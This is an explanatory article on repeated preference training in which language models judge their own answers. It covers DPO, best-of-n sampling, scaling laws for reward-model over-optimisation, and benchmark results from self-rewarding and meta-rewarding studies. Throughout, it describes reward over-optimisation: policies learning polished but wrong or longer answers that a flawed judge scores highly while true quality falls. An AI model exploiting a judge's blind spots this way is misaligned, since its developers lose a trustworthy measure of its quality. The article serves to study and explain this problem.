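# Repeated preference training on a model's own judgements: diminishing returns and over-optimisation

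## How a model is trained on its own judgements, round by round

Preference training is one of the last stages in making a chatbot. A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller, more selective set of data so that it answers requests well. In preference training, the data are comparisons that record which of two answers to a prompt is better. People used to supply nearly all the comparisons, but in a more recent variant the model supplies them by writing several answers to each prompt and grading them. Developers train the model on the results, then repeat the process with the new model.

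The first rounds usually help. Later rounds tend to add less (diminishing returns), and sometimes the grades keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse (over-optimisation). Both effects result from how the loop works.

The policy is the language model that writes answers, and the judge is whatever grades them. In self-judging, the policy grades its own answers. A round is one pass of writing, grading and fine-tuning.

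### One round

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) set out a recipe that later studies often use as their baseline. They started with Llama 2 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and fine-tuned it on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. The first round of training on the model's own judgements starts from the resulting model, which they call M1.

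1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. M1 writes four candidate answers to each prompt. The sampling is random enough for the four to differ.
3. M1 grades each answer out of 5, three times over, and the average becomes the answer's score.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair, one chosen and one rejected. The middle two drop out. If the top and bottom scores are equal, the prompt yields no pair.
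5. Fine-tuning shifts M1 towards the chosen answers and away from the rejected ones. The result is M2.

M2 then did both the writing and the grading. The first pass had produced 3,964 pairs, and the second produced 6,942. Training on the second set yielded M3, the last model in the experiment.

The grading rubric awards an answer up to five points, one each for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, answering its basics usefully, being clear and complete in the manner of an assistant, and offering expert, closely tailored content with nothing superfluous. Before any training on grading examples, the model's scores under this rubric ordered two answers the way human annotators had 65.1% of the time, compared with 26.6% under a prompt that described five quality levels to choose from. When Yuan and colleagues left out the grading examples, the scores tended to converge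 on 4, nearly every prompt ended in a tie or an unreadable grade, and the first pass yielded only 541 preference pairs.

The loop also isn't fully closed, because it relies on outside models. One wrote the prompts. Another, Claude 2, compared answers from successive checkpoints on 253 validation prompts, and the team used its verdicts for early stopping, which guarded against training too long within a round.

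Yuan and colleagues tried the simpler method of leaving out rejected answers and adding 11,254 answers with a perfect score to the ordinary fine-tuning data. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons against the starting model and lost 30%, so the added answers made almost no difference. Most of the useful training signal seems to come from the contrast between the preferred and rejected answers in each pair.

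### From a pair to a change in the model

The fine-tuning step uses direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from an older statistical model of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose each answer *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden quality, a number *r(x, y)*. The probability that a labeller prefers the first of two answers is then

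$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference in quality counts. Equal answers give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

The traditional route from here has two stages. Developers fit a reward model, a network that assigns each answer a numerical score, to a set of human comparisons. They then use reinforcement learning to push the policy towards high scores, minus a penalty for moving too far:

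$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the policy generates answer *y* to prompt *x*, and π_ref(*y*|*x*) is the same probability for the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before training. KL divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are. It is computed by sampling answers from the policy and averaging the logarithm of the ratio of π to π_ref. It is zero when the models are identical and grows as the policy generates more answers that are rare under the reference model. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

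DPO gets rid of the separate reward model. The penalised objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by *e* to the power *r*/β and rescales. Read backwards, the solution expresses an answer's reward as β log(π/π_ref), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another, so the expression fits straight into the Bradley–Terry formula and gives a loss, the quantity that training drives down:

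$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

The chosen answer is *y_w* (for "winner") and the rejected one is *y_l*; θ stands for the policy's parameters, and 𝔼 means an average over all pairs. Each logarithm measures how much more likely training has made that answer than it was at the start. The loss falls as the chosen answer's logarithm rises relative to the rejected one's. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the effect is strongest for pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order.

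The parameter β controls how far the policy moves from the reference model to fit a given preference, and a small β lets it move much further. When training starts, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the formula gives a 50% probability that the chosen answer is preferred. To reach 90%, the policy's odds of producing the chosen answer rather than the rejected one must shift by a factor of 9 if β is 1, and by a factor of about 3.5 billion if β is 0.1. The larger shift is possible because the probability of an answer is a product over hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words), so a change of about 8% per token over 300 tokens is enough. Yuan and colleagues used a β of 0.1, and Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5.

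The loss uses only which response in a pair the judge scored higher, not the scores themselves. A pair scored 5 and 1 therefore counts as much in training as a pair scored 4.33 and 4, even though the second verdict is narrow and doubtful.

Repetition also changes what the penalty does. In the iterated DPO experiments of *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), each cycle uses its starting model as the reference, so β limits how far the model moves in each cycle, but not how far it moves from the original model overall. On a 4-billion-parameter model, repeated DPO could strongly amplify a personality trait when each cycle continued from the previous model, but it amplified nothing in the runs where each cycle restarted from the original.

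### Three kinds of judge

The loop predates self-judging. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced it as Iterative DPO in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, with a fixed external reward model as the judge. For each prompt, they sampled four answers and kept only the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest, a selection rule that Yuan and colleagues adopted. The reward model stays fixed while the policy changes, so after some training the policy writes answers unlike any in the data the reward model was trained on.

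One remedy is to retrain the reward model in every round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes a cycle in which developers collect new comparisons of the latest policy's answers, train a new reward model on them, optimise the policy against it, and start again. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the traditional two-stage method.) Large developers work in a similar way. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds for models of up to 405 billion parameters. In each round, annotators compared new answers. Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, but used mainly the latest batches for DPO. This keeps the reward model up to date but requires new human labels in every round.

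Using the policy as its own judge largely removes the cost of outside supervision. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) say the main attraction is avoiding the cost of scaling up that supervision, along with its patchy coverage and consistency. Yuan and colleagues also hoped that the judge would improve during training, which a frozen reward model cannot do. Grading an answer is itself a task of following instructions, so a model that improves at following instructions may improve at grading too. In their runs, agreement with human rankings rose slightly, from 78.7% for M1 to 81.7% for M3. An obvious hazard is that every update to the writer also changes the judge, and Zhu and colleagues describe the record so far as mixed, with the same recipe helping in some settings and collapsing in others.

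A model can judge its own answers without a rubric. The theoretical analysis in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses the log-probability that the model assigns to its own answer as the score. Self-judging has also been used beyond research models. The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had its one-trillion-parameter model rank its own answers on tasks such as creative writing, where answers can't be checked, by comparing them in pairs against rubrics. Moonshot used reinforcement learning instead of DPO and kept updating the judge with results from tasks that do have checkable answers, so its model is weak evidence of what pure self-judging does at that size. Most of the public evidence on pure self-judging comes from models of 70 billion parameters or fewer.

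### Proxy score, true score and win rate

Whichever judge is used, training pushes up the proxy score, which is the number the judge gives. The true score is the quality that number is supposed to represent. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that with a fixed reward model, the proxy score almost always rises, while the true score usually rises for a while and then often starts to fall.

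Experimenters can't measure the true score directly, so they approximate it with human raters, questions that have checkable answers, or a stronger model. Wolf and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human labellers and trained much smaller reward models, of 70 and 160 million parameters, on its labels. This makes both scores available for every answer, but the "true" score is itself the output of a neural network.

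General chat performance is usually measured by win rate, the share of prompts on which an evaluator prefers the model's answer to a fixed opponent's. AlpacaEval, the most common benchmark in this literature, has 805 instructions. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes its set-up, in which GPT-4 Turbo supplies the opposing answers and an evaluator built on the same model estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of those probabilities. A model compared with itself gets 50%.

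The evaluator strongly favours longer answers. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, its win rate against its own standard answers dropped to 22.9%, and when they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression to the evaluator's judgements with three terms: which model wrote the answer, how much longer it is than the opponent's, and how hard the instruction is. They then set the length term to zero and recompute the average. The result is the length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would have been if the two answers had been equally long. With this correction, the win rate under the same two prompts varies only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also brings the ranking of models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on pairs of anonymous answers, raising the rank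 correlation from 0.94 to 0.98.

That makes it a better proxy, but still an imperfect one, because the regression removes the effect of length but not any bias the evaluator may have towards, say, bulleted lists. The human judgements used as a benchmark are also noisy. In one of the summarisation comparisons that Rafailov and colleagues ran, two people agreed on the better summary only 65% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with people about as often.

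### A worked example

Suppose the prompt is "Does water boil at a lower temperature up a mountain, and what does that mean for cooking pasta?" Water does boil at a lower temperature there because the air pressure is lower, so pasta takes longer to cook. The policy writes four answers and grades each three times. The last column gives each answer's true quality on the same scale, but the policy has no access to it.

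| Answer | Self-given scores | Average | True quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. Correct and complete | 4, 4, 5 | 4.33 | 5 |
| B. Long and polished, but claims the pasta cooks faster | 5, 5, 4 | 4.67 | 1 |
| C. Correct, one line, no reason given | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | 3 |
| D. Correct, but wanders off the point | 4, 3, 4 | 3.67 | 4 |

The judge ranks A, D and C in the right order but wrongly gives B the top score, so the preference pair is B over C. DPO will now make B, a polished mistake, more likely relative to C, a plain correct reply. A reliable judge would have produced the pair A over B. The judge was right about A and D, but neither appears in the training data. Averaging three gradings did not help because it reduces only random variation, and this error occurs in all three.

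M1 agreed with human rankings on 78.7% of comparisons, so it ordered roughly one pair in five the wrong way round. It did worse at the top of the scale, where the answers it gave a perfect 5 were the human favourite 41.5% of the time. Picking at random would have found the favourite about 35% of the time, since each prompt in that test had 2.85 ranked answers on average. People had written the answers in that test, so it is an imperfect guide to how well M1 graded its own. In the training loop, a pair like B over C goes into the training set alongside thousands of others, and the resulting model writes and grades the answers for the next round.

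## Why a proxy score keeps rising after true quality has peaked

In the first round, the judge prefers a polished mistake to a plain correct answer in only a minority of pairs, such as B over C, so training on its preferences does more good than harm at first. But training changes which answers the policy writes, and a judge that ranks the early answers well may rank the later ones badly. The simplest case to study is a separate reward model that stays fixed while the policy is trained against it.

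### A large reward model in place of human raters

The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). To avoid the cost of human ratings, Gao and colleagues replaced people with a large reward model, as Wolf and colleagues later did. They treated the score from this "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, as the true score. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

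The experiments used two optimisation methods. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, leaving the policy's parameters unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters step by step. Under both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the winning answer was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, the winner was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, an answer about potholes won, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

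For those averages, Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas fit well. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The gold score, measured from a starting value of zero, is then

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants *a* and *b* are fitted separately for each method and depend on the proxy. Roughly, *a* measures how much the first steps improve true quality, and *b* measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*). Its formula was chosen using data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable near *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite.

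### How far best-of-n moves the policy

For best-of-n, nobody has to estimate the KL divergence by sampling, because a formula supplies it. Rank all the answers the policy might write by proxy score, and let *u* be the fraction of the policy's output that ranks below a given answer. For one random answer, *u* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers it has density *n u*^(*n*−1), which piles up near 1. The KL divergence between the two distributions is then

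$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Distance therefore grows very slowly with the number of samples. With the made-up constants *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.3, the best-of-n curve gives these values:

| n | KL | d | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 200 | 4.30 | 2.07 | 0.78 |
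| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

The first three extra samples raise true quality by 0.61, the next 39 raise it by about 0.23, and the 157 after that lower it by 0.05. Returns diminish up to n = 43, after which over-optimisation sets in.

The KL formula is accurate when the policy is unlikely to write the same answer twice among its n samples, a condition that many papers have ignored. This is a fair assumption for long free-form text but not for yes-or-no questions. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence and can be far too high. Their counterexample is a model with only two possible answers, both equally likely. The best-of-n policy can at most give the better answer every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without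 limit as n increases.

Reinforcement learning moves a model much further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n does for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence under reinforcement learning grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, because each step starts from where the last one ended. The same KL value therefore doesn't indicate the same amount of optimisation under the two methods. When the gold score is plotted against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, the curves for the two methods look much more alike, although reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher peak.

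### What makes the curve turn

Random error in the judge can't by itself explain why true quality falls. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of the true score and independent noise, both normally distributed. Picking answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for noise that happens to raise the score. The true score therefore rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. If the true score and the noise have equal variance, the true score rises on average by half a point for each point gained on the proxy.

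True quality falls only if the judge is systematically wrong about the sort of answer that training makes more common. Gao and colleagues expect such errors to account for most of the decline they measured. Once the policy's answers no longer resemble the reward model's training data, the patterns in that data stop holding. Gao and colleagues interpret the fitted coefficient *a* as reflecting noise in the reward model's scores and *b* as reflecting its failures on unfamiliar answers, but their experiments did not separate the two causes.

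Larger proxy reward models did better, with *b* falling smoothly as they grew. More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same data four times made no difference, whereas four times as many distinct comparisons helped a lot. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one of 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Only these two policy sizes were compared, and both are small by today's standards.

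Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty, but in a separate set they varied its strength and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy stop earlier but did not produce a higher gold score at any given distance. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. If it holds, the penalty prevents over-optimisation only by limiting the total distance, which it doesn't do in a loop that resets its reference model every round.

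The problem persists in newer models. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) describe the same breakdown when extended reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks uses a reward model that outputs a single number. They argue that one number has to combine helpfulness, accuracy, safety and style, so training improves whichever of these the score is most sensitive to and neglects the rest. They replaced the reward model with a judge that scores several dimensions separately, and added a controller that intervenes when one dimension starts to dominate. Starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this method reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.5%, compared with 41.9% when using a single-number judge trained on the same comparisons. These win rates are also proxy scores, but the training did not optimise them.

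### The same hump without a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether DPO can over-optimise a proxy even though it trains directly on preference pairs. The task was summarising Reddit posts, with about 92,000 human-labelled pairs. The study used models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters from the open Pythia family and seven values of β. GPT-4 Turbo compared their summaries with human-written ones on 256 held-out posts. A win rate from a sample of that size has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the overall shape of the curves is better evidence than any single value.

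They also compared three losses, DPO, SLiC and IPO. Each depends on the margin, which is β times the difference between how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer and how much it has raised that of the rejected one. The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin widens, however wide it already is. The SLiC loss stops falling once the margin reaches 1. The IPO loss is lowest when the margin is exactly 1 and rises on either side.

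For all three, win rates rose as the policy moved away from the reference, then fell as it moved further. With a loose constraint, most runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse while the KL divergence kept rising. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in *d*, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as Gao's formula, so these data don't show which of the two is right.

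Over-optimisation depended on both model size and the loss function. The 1-billion-parameter model began to over-optimise almost immediately. At 6.9 billion parameters, DPO and SLiC still led to over-optimisation, but IPO led to little or none. Rafailov and colleagues did not have the computing power to test larger models. They saw a similar rise and fall in quality with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on a different dataset, so the effect is unlikely to be specific to summarisation or the Pythia models.

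The cause is DPO's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref). Training fits this reward to the preference pairs in the data, but the pairs cover a tiny fraction of what the policy could write, and the loss barely constrains the rest. Suppose the data contain two contradictory labels, one preferring answer 1 to answer 2 and the other the reverse. The best fit makes the two answers equally likely. A policy can do this by giving each answer 50%, or by giving both very little probability and nearly all of it to a third answer that appears in no pair. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a toy problem with a single preference pair. Under all three losses, a substantial share of probability ended up on sequences absent from the data, although the DPO results varied considerably between runs.

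Within a given model size, the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking preference pairs also had no clear relation to the policy's win rate, so a developer who watches the training loss would miss the peak in quality.

These experiments used human labels and a single pass over fixed data, so they show that the training step can over-optimise without self-judging or repeated rounds. A loop with several rounds adds the policy's new answers to the training data, which fixes part of the coverage problem if the judge ranks those answers correctly.

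### Why rounds add up

Because the loop resets its reference model every round, the effects of the rounds multiply. Call the starting policy π₀ and the judge's score *r*. The exact solution of the penalised objective gives the best policy in the first round:

$$\pi_1(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z_1(x)}\,\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

*Z*₁ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. The second round does the same with π₁ as the reference, which multiplies by *e* to the power *r*/β once more. After *T* rounds,

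$$\pi_T(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y|x)\,e^{T\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the same policy that a single round would produce with β divided by *T*. Ten tightly constrained rounds at β = 1 therefore give the same policy as one loosely constrained round at β = 0.1. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) gives the single step for iterated DPO, and *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves the result for *T* rounds in a setting where a program checks the answers. If the reference stayed at π₀ throughout, the exact optimum would be π₁ in every round, so further rounds would change nothing.

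The derivation assumes that every round reaches the exact optimum and that the judge never changes. Real training meets neither condition fully. DPO learns from a finite set of pairs, and if one answer always beats another, its loss has no finite minimum, so the length of training limits the policy's movement as much as β does. Forming pairs from the best and worst of many samples also changes the target. When a model judges itself, the judge changes with every update. Some developers deliberately retrain their judge, which reduces over-optimisation, though Wolf and colleagues still measured some after four rounds. The formula is best read as a baseline for the effect of repetition alone.

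Even if ten small rounds equal one large one, using several rounds has a practical advantage in sampling. A single large round draws all its training answers from the original policy, which may hardly ever write a very good one, while several rounds draw their later samples from an improved policy. Shu and colleagues prove that, for the same total number of samples, training in several rounds is at least as likely to sample a high-scoring type of answer, as long as the original policy could write it at all.

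*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a further benefit of resetting the reference. With a fixed reference, the policy can get near the maximum reward only if the penalty is weak. But under a weak penalty, training can first drive the best answers to almost zero probability, even while the average reward is rising, and then take exponentially long to recover them. The paper constructs a case where this happens even though the starting model needs at most about six samples, on average, to produce a best answer. Resetting the reference allows a strong penalty in each round, which keeps every step manageable, and the policy still eventually reaches the maximum.

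This guarantee helps if the reward is right, but with a flawed judge it means the policy ends up giving whatever answers the judge scores highest. As *T* grows, π_*T* puts all its probability on those answers, however strong the penalty within each round.

### Three kinds of answer over five rounds

Suppose the policy writes three kinds of answer to a prompt. Plain answers have a true score of 0, good ones 1 and flawed ones −1. The judge scores plain and good answers correctly, at 0 and 1, but gives the flawed ones 1.5. At the start 60% of answers are plain, 39% are good and only 1% are flawed. With β = 1, the formula gives the following (shares are rounded, and the last column repeats the calculation with a judge that gives every answer its true score):

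| Rounds | Plain | Good | Flawed | Mean proxy score | Mean true score | Mean score, perfect judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 35% | 62% | 3% | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 16% | 78% | 5% | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 6% | 84% | 10% | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 2% | 82% | 16% | 1.05 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 1% | 76% | 24% | 1.11 | 0.52 | 0.99 |

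For two rounds, training with the flawed judge works almost as well as training with the perfect one. The third round adds only 0.01 to the true score. The fourth and fifth together lower it by more than the second and third raised it, even though the proxy score rises in every round.

The judge stays the same throughout, but the answers it ranks change. At the start, nearly every comparison is between a plain answer and a good one, and the judge gets those right. Once most of the plain answers are gone, the remaining comparisons are between good and flawed answers, and the judge gets all of those wrong. When two answers of different kinds are drawn from the same policy, the judge orders them correctly 96% of the time for the starting policy, 38% after round 3 and 3% after round 5. An accuracy like the 78.7% that Yuan and colleagues measured for M1 therefore applies to one particular set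 of answers, and may not hold for the answers the policy writes three rounds later.

The same drift affects the real loop, which samples four candidates per prompt. Under the starting policy, about 4% of prompts yield at least one flawed answer. That share rises to 33% after round 3 and 66% after round 5. Because the judge gives flawed answers its highest score, nearly all of those prompts end up with a flawed answer as the chosen response in their preference pair.

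As *T*/β increases, the mean true score changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the true and proxy scores, measured over the current policy's answers. The covariance is positive if answers that the judge scores higher also tend to be better. In the example, it starts at 0.22, falls to 0.07 after round 2 and is −0.04 after round 3. True quality peaks when the covariance passes through zero, at which point the judge's higher-scoring answers from the current policy no longer tend to be better.

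True quality does not always rise to a single peak and then fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four patterns it can follow as optimisation gets stronger: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and decline from the outset. The paper's theorem, which covers both best-of-n and the exponential weighting used here, allows at most one turning point. It is stated for any bounded true score, which looks too strong. If quality alternated between good and bad several times as the proxy score increased, training could take the policy through several peaks. The theorem holds if quality changes direction only once as the proxy score increases, as it does in the example.

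### Gains shrink even under a perfect judge

The last column of the table rises every round, but by less each time: 0.25, 0.19, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.02. The gains shrink because there is less left to improve, not because anything is going wrong. After five rounds, 99% of the answers are good.

As *T*/β increases, the mean proxy score rises at a rate equal to the variance of the proxy score among the policy's current answers (Shu et al.). Variance is never negative, so under the exact updates the mean proxy score can't fall, however poor the judge is. When the answers all score about the same, the mean stops rising. With the flawed judge in the example, the variance drops from 0.25 at the start to 0.05 after five rounds.

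The gains can grow for several rounds before they start to shrink. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers are good, with a score of 1, and the other 99% score 0. With β = 1, successive rounds raise the share of good answers to 3%, 7%, 17%, 36%, 60%, 80% and 92%, so the largest gain comes in the fifth round. A small gain in the first round on a hard task can therefore mean that good answers are still rare, rather than that little improvement is left.

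This also makes the two effects hard to tell apart from inside the loop. In the three-answer example, the proxy score rises by 0.26, 0.20, 0.12, 0.07 and 0.06 in successive rounds with the flawed judge, and by 0.25, 0.19, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.02 with the perfect judge. Both curves flatten in much the same way, and training with the flawed judge even appears to produce more improvement in the later rounds. Only an outside measure of quality would show that the policy trained with the flawed judge has been getting worse since round 3.

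## How much each further round adds

The evaluator models behind benchmarks such as AlpacaEval give an outside but imperfect measure of quality. When Yuan and colleagues ran their loop on Llama 2 70B, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 was 9.94% for M1, 15.38% for M2 and 20.44% for M3. They call these iterations 1 to 3, but M1 is the starting model, so there were only two rounds of training on the model's own judgements. The first added 5.4 percentage points and the second added 5.1.

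Head-to-head comparisons suggest that the second round added less than the first. On 256 test prompts, with GPT-4 as the evaluator, M2 beat M1 on 55.5% and lost on 11.7%, a margin of 44 points. M3 beat M2 by 47.7% to 12.5%, a margin of 35 points, even though the second round used nearly twice as many preference pairs. These win rates don't correct for length, and M3's answers were more than twice as long as M1's.

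The gains also varied by type of task. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10, the score for mathematics, coding and reasoning rose from 3.83 to 4.17 over the two rounds, while the score for the other categories rose from 8.55 to 9.10. On AlpacaEval, the win rate barely changed for mathematics and logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the training mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. They also point out that their seed prompts contained few reasoning tasks, so different prompts might improve the results on reasoning.

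### Training the judge as well

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) starts from the idea that gains level off because the loop trains the model to write but not to judge. The experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, first fine-tuned on grading examples derived from human rankings. It ran four rounds, each with 5,000 prompts, seven answers per prompt and up to 11 gradings per answer. One version trained only on pairs of answers, as Yuan and colleagues had done. The other also trained on pairs of gradings, ranked by a "meta-judge", which is the same model prompted to choose the more accurate of two gradings of an answer.

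1. For each prompt, the procedure picks the answer whose scores vary most, since that is where the judge is least certain.
2. The meta-judge compares the gradings of that answer two at a time. With 11 gradings, there are 55 such comparisons. It makes each one twice, with the order swapped, because models often favour whichever option comes first.
3. A win from the favoured position counts for less. If 60% of all wins go to the grading shown first, a win from first place counts 0.4 and a win from second place 0.6.
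4. A statistical fit turns the weighted wins into an Elo score for each grading, as in chess ratings. The fit uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with gradings in place of answers.
5. The gradings with the highest and lowest Elo scores become the chosen and rejected halves of a pair. The procedure drops pairs whose chosen grading is too long.
6. DPO then trains the model on the pairs of gradings together with the usual pairs of answers.

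Both versions preferred shorter answers when scores were close. Their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

| Training pairs | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers only | 25.47% | 26.93% | 30.38% | 34.87% | 35.49% |
| Answers and gradings | 25.47% | 27.85% | 32.66% | 35.45% | 39.44% |

Without judge training, the gains were 1.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 0.6 points, rising through the third round and then falling sharply in the fourth. With judge training, they were 2.4, 4.8, 2.8 and 4.0 points and showed no clear decline.

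The timing makes this harder to interpret. The second version trained on gradings only in the first two rounds, because the meta-judge's preference for one position persisted and held back improvement. It led by 0.6 points after round 3, and most of its final lead appeared in round 4, when both versions were training on answers alone. An improved judge could still have produced that lead by choosing better pairs, but chance could also explain it, because with 805 prompts a win rate near 35% has a standard error of up to about 1.7 points.

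The results are less impressive on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions. From a starting score of 24.2%, the version without judge training scored 23.2%, 26.3%, 28.2% and 27.3% over four rounds, and the version with it scored 25.1%, 27.4%, 27.6% and 29.1%. The 95% confidence intervals extend about two points either way, so those for the final scores overlap. Training the judge probably helps, but one run of each version isn't enough to establish that it prevents the slowdown.

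### Runs that stalled

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran four rounds of ordinary self-judging on five models, with GPT-4o as the AlpacaEval 2 evaluator. These are the length-controlled win rates:

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.99% | 3.93% | 2.74% | 2.57% | 3.37% |
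| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.73% | 13.29% | 17.00% | 17.54% | 19.92% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 19.96% | 29.42% | 33.51% | 33.14% | 35.57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.45% | 19.82% | 21.66% | 20.24% | 21.53% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.72% | 17.98% | 18.97% | 26.15% | 25.48% |

Round 1 brought the largest gain for every model except Mistral-7B, which improved most in round 3. Qwen2.5-7B gained 8.4 points in the first round and only 1.7 in the next three combined. The smallest model rose to 3.93%, then fell to 2.74% and 2.57%, below its starting point. At win rates this low, the standard error is about 0.6 points, so the fall may be noise, but three further rounds brought no substantial improvement.

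Chen, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *TSO*, report a similar stall in a larger model. They trained a 66-billion-parameter model in three stages and tested it on AlignBench, a Chinese-language benchmark scored out of 10. The model started at 6.08 and scored 6.22, 6.12 and 6.21 after the successive stages. Chen and colleagues call this a self-reward baseline, but an outside model, Qwen2 72B, graded the answers, so a judge that deteriorated during training can't have caused the stall. Wang and colleagues also tried an outside judge, the 13-billion-parameter grading model Auto-J, on Llama-3.1-8B. The length-controlled win rate reached 21.43% in round 3, then fell to 19.59%.

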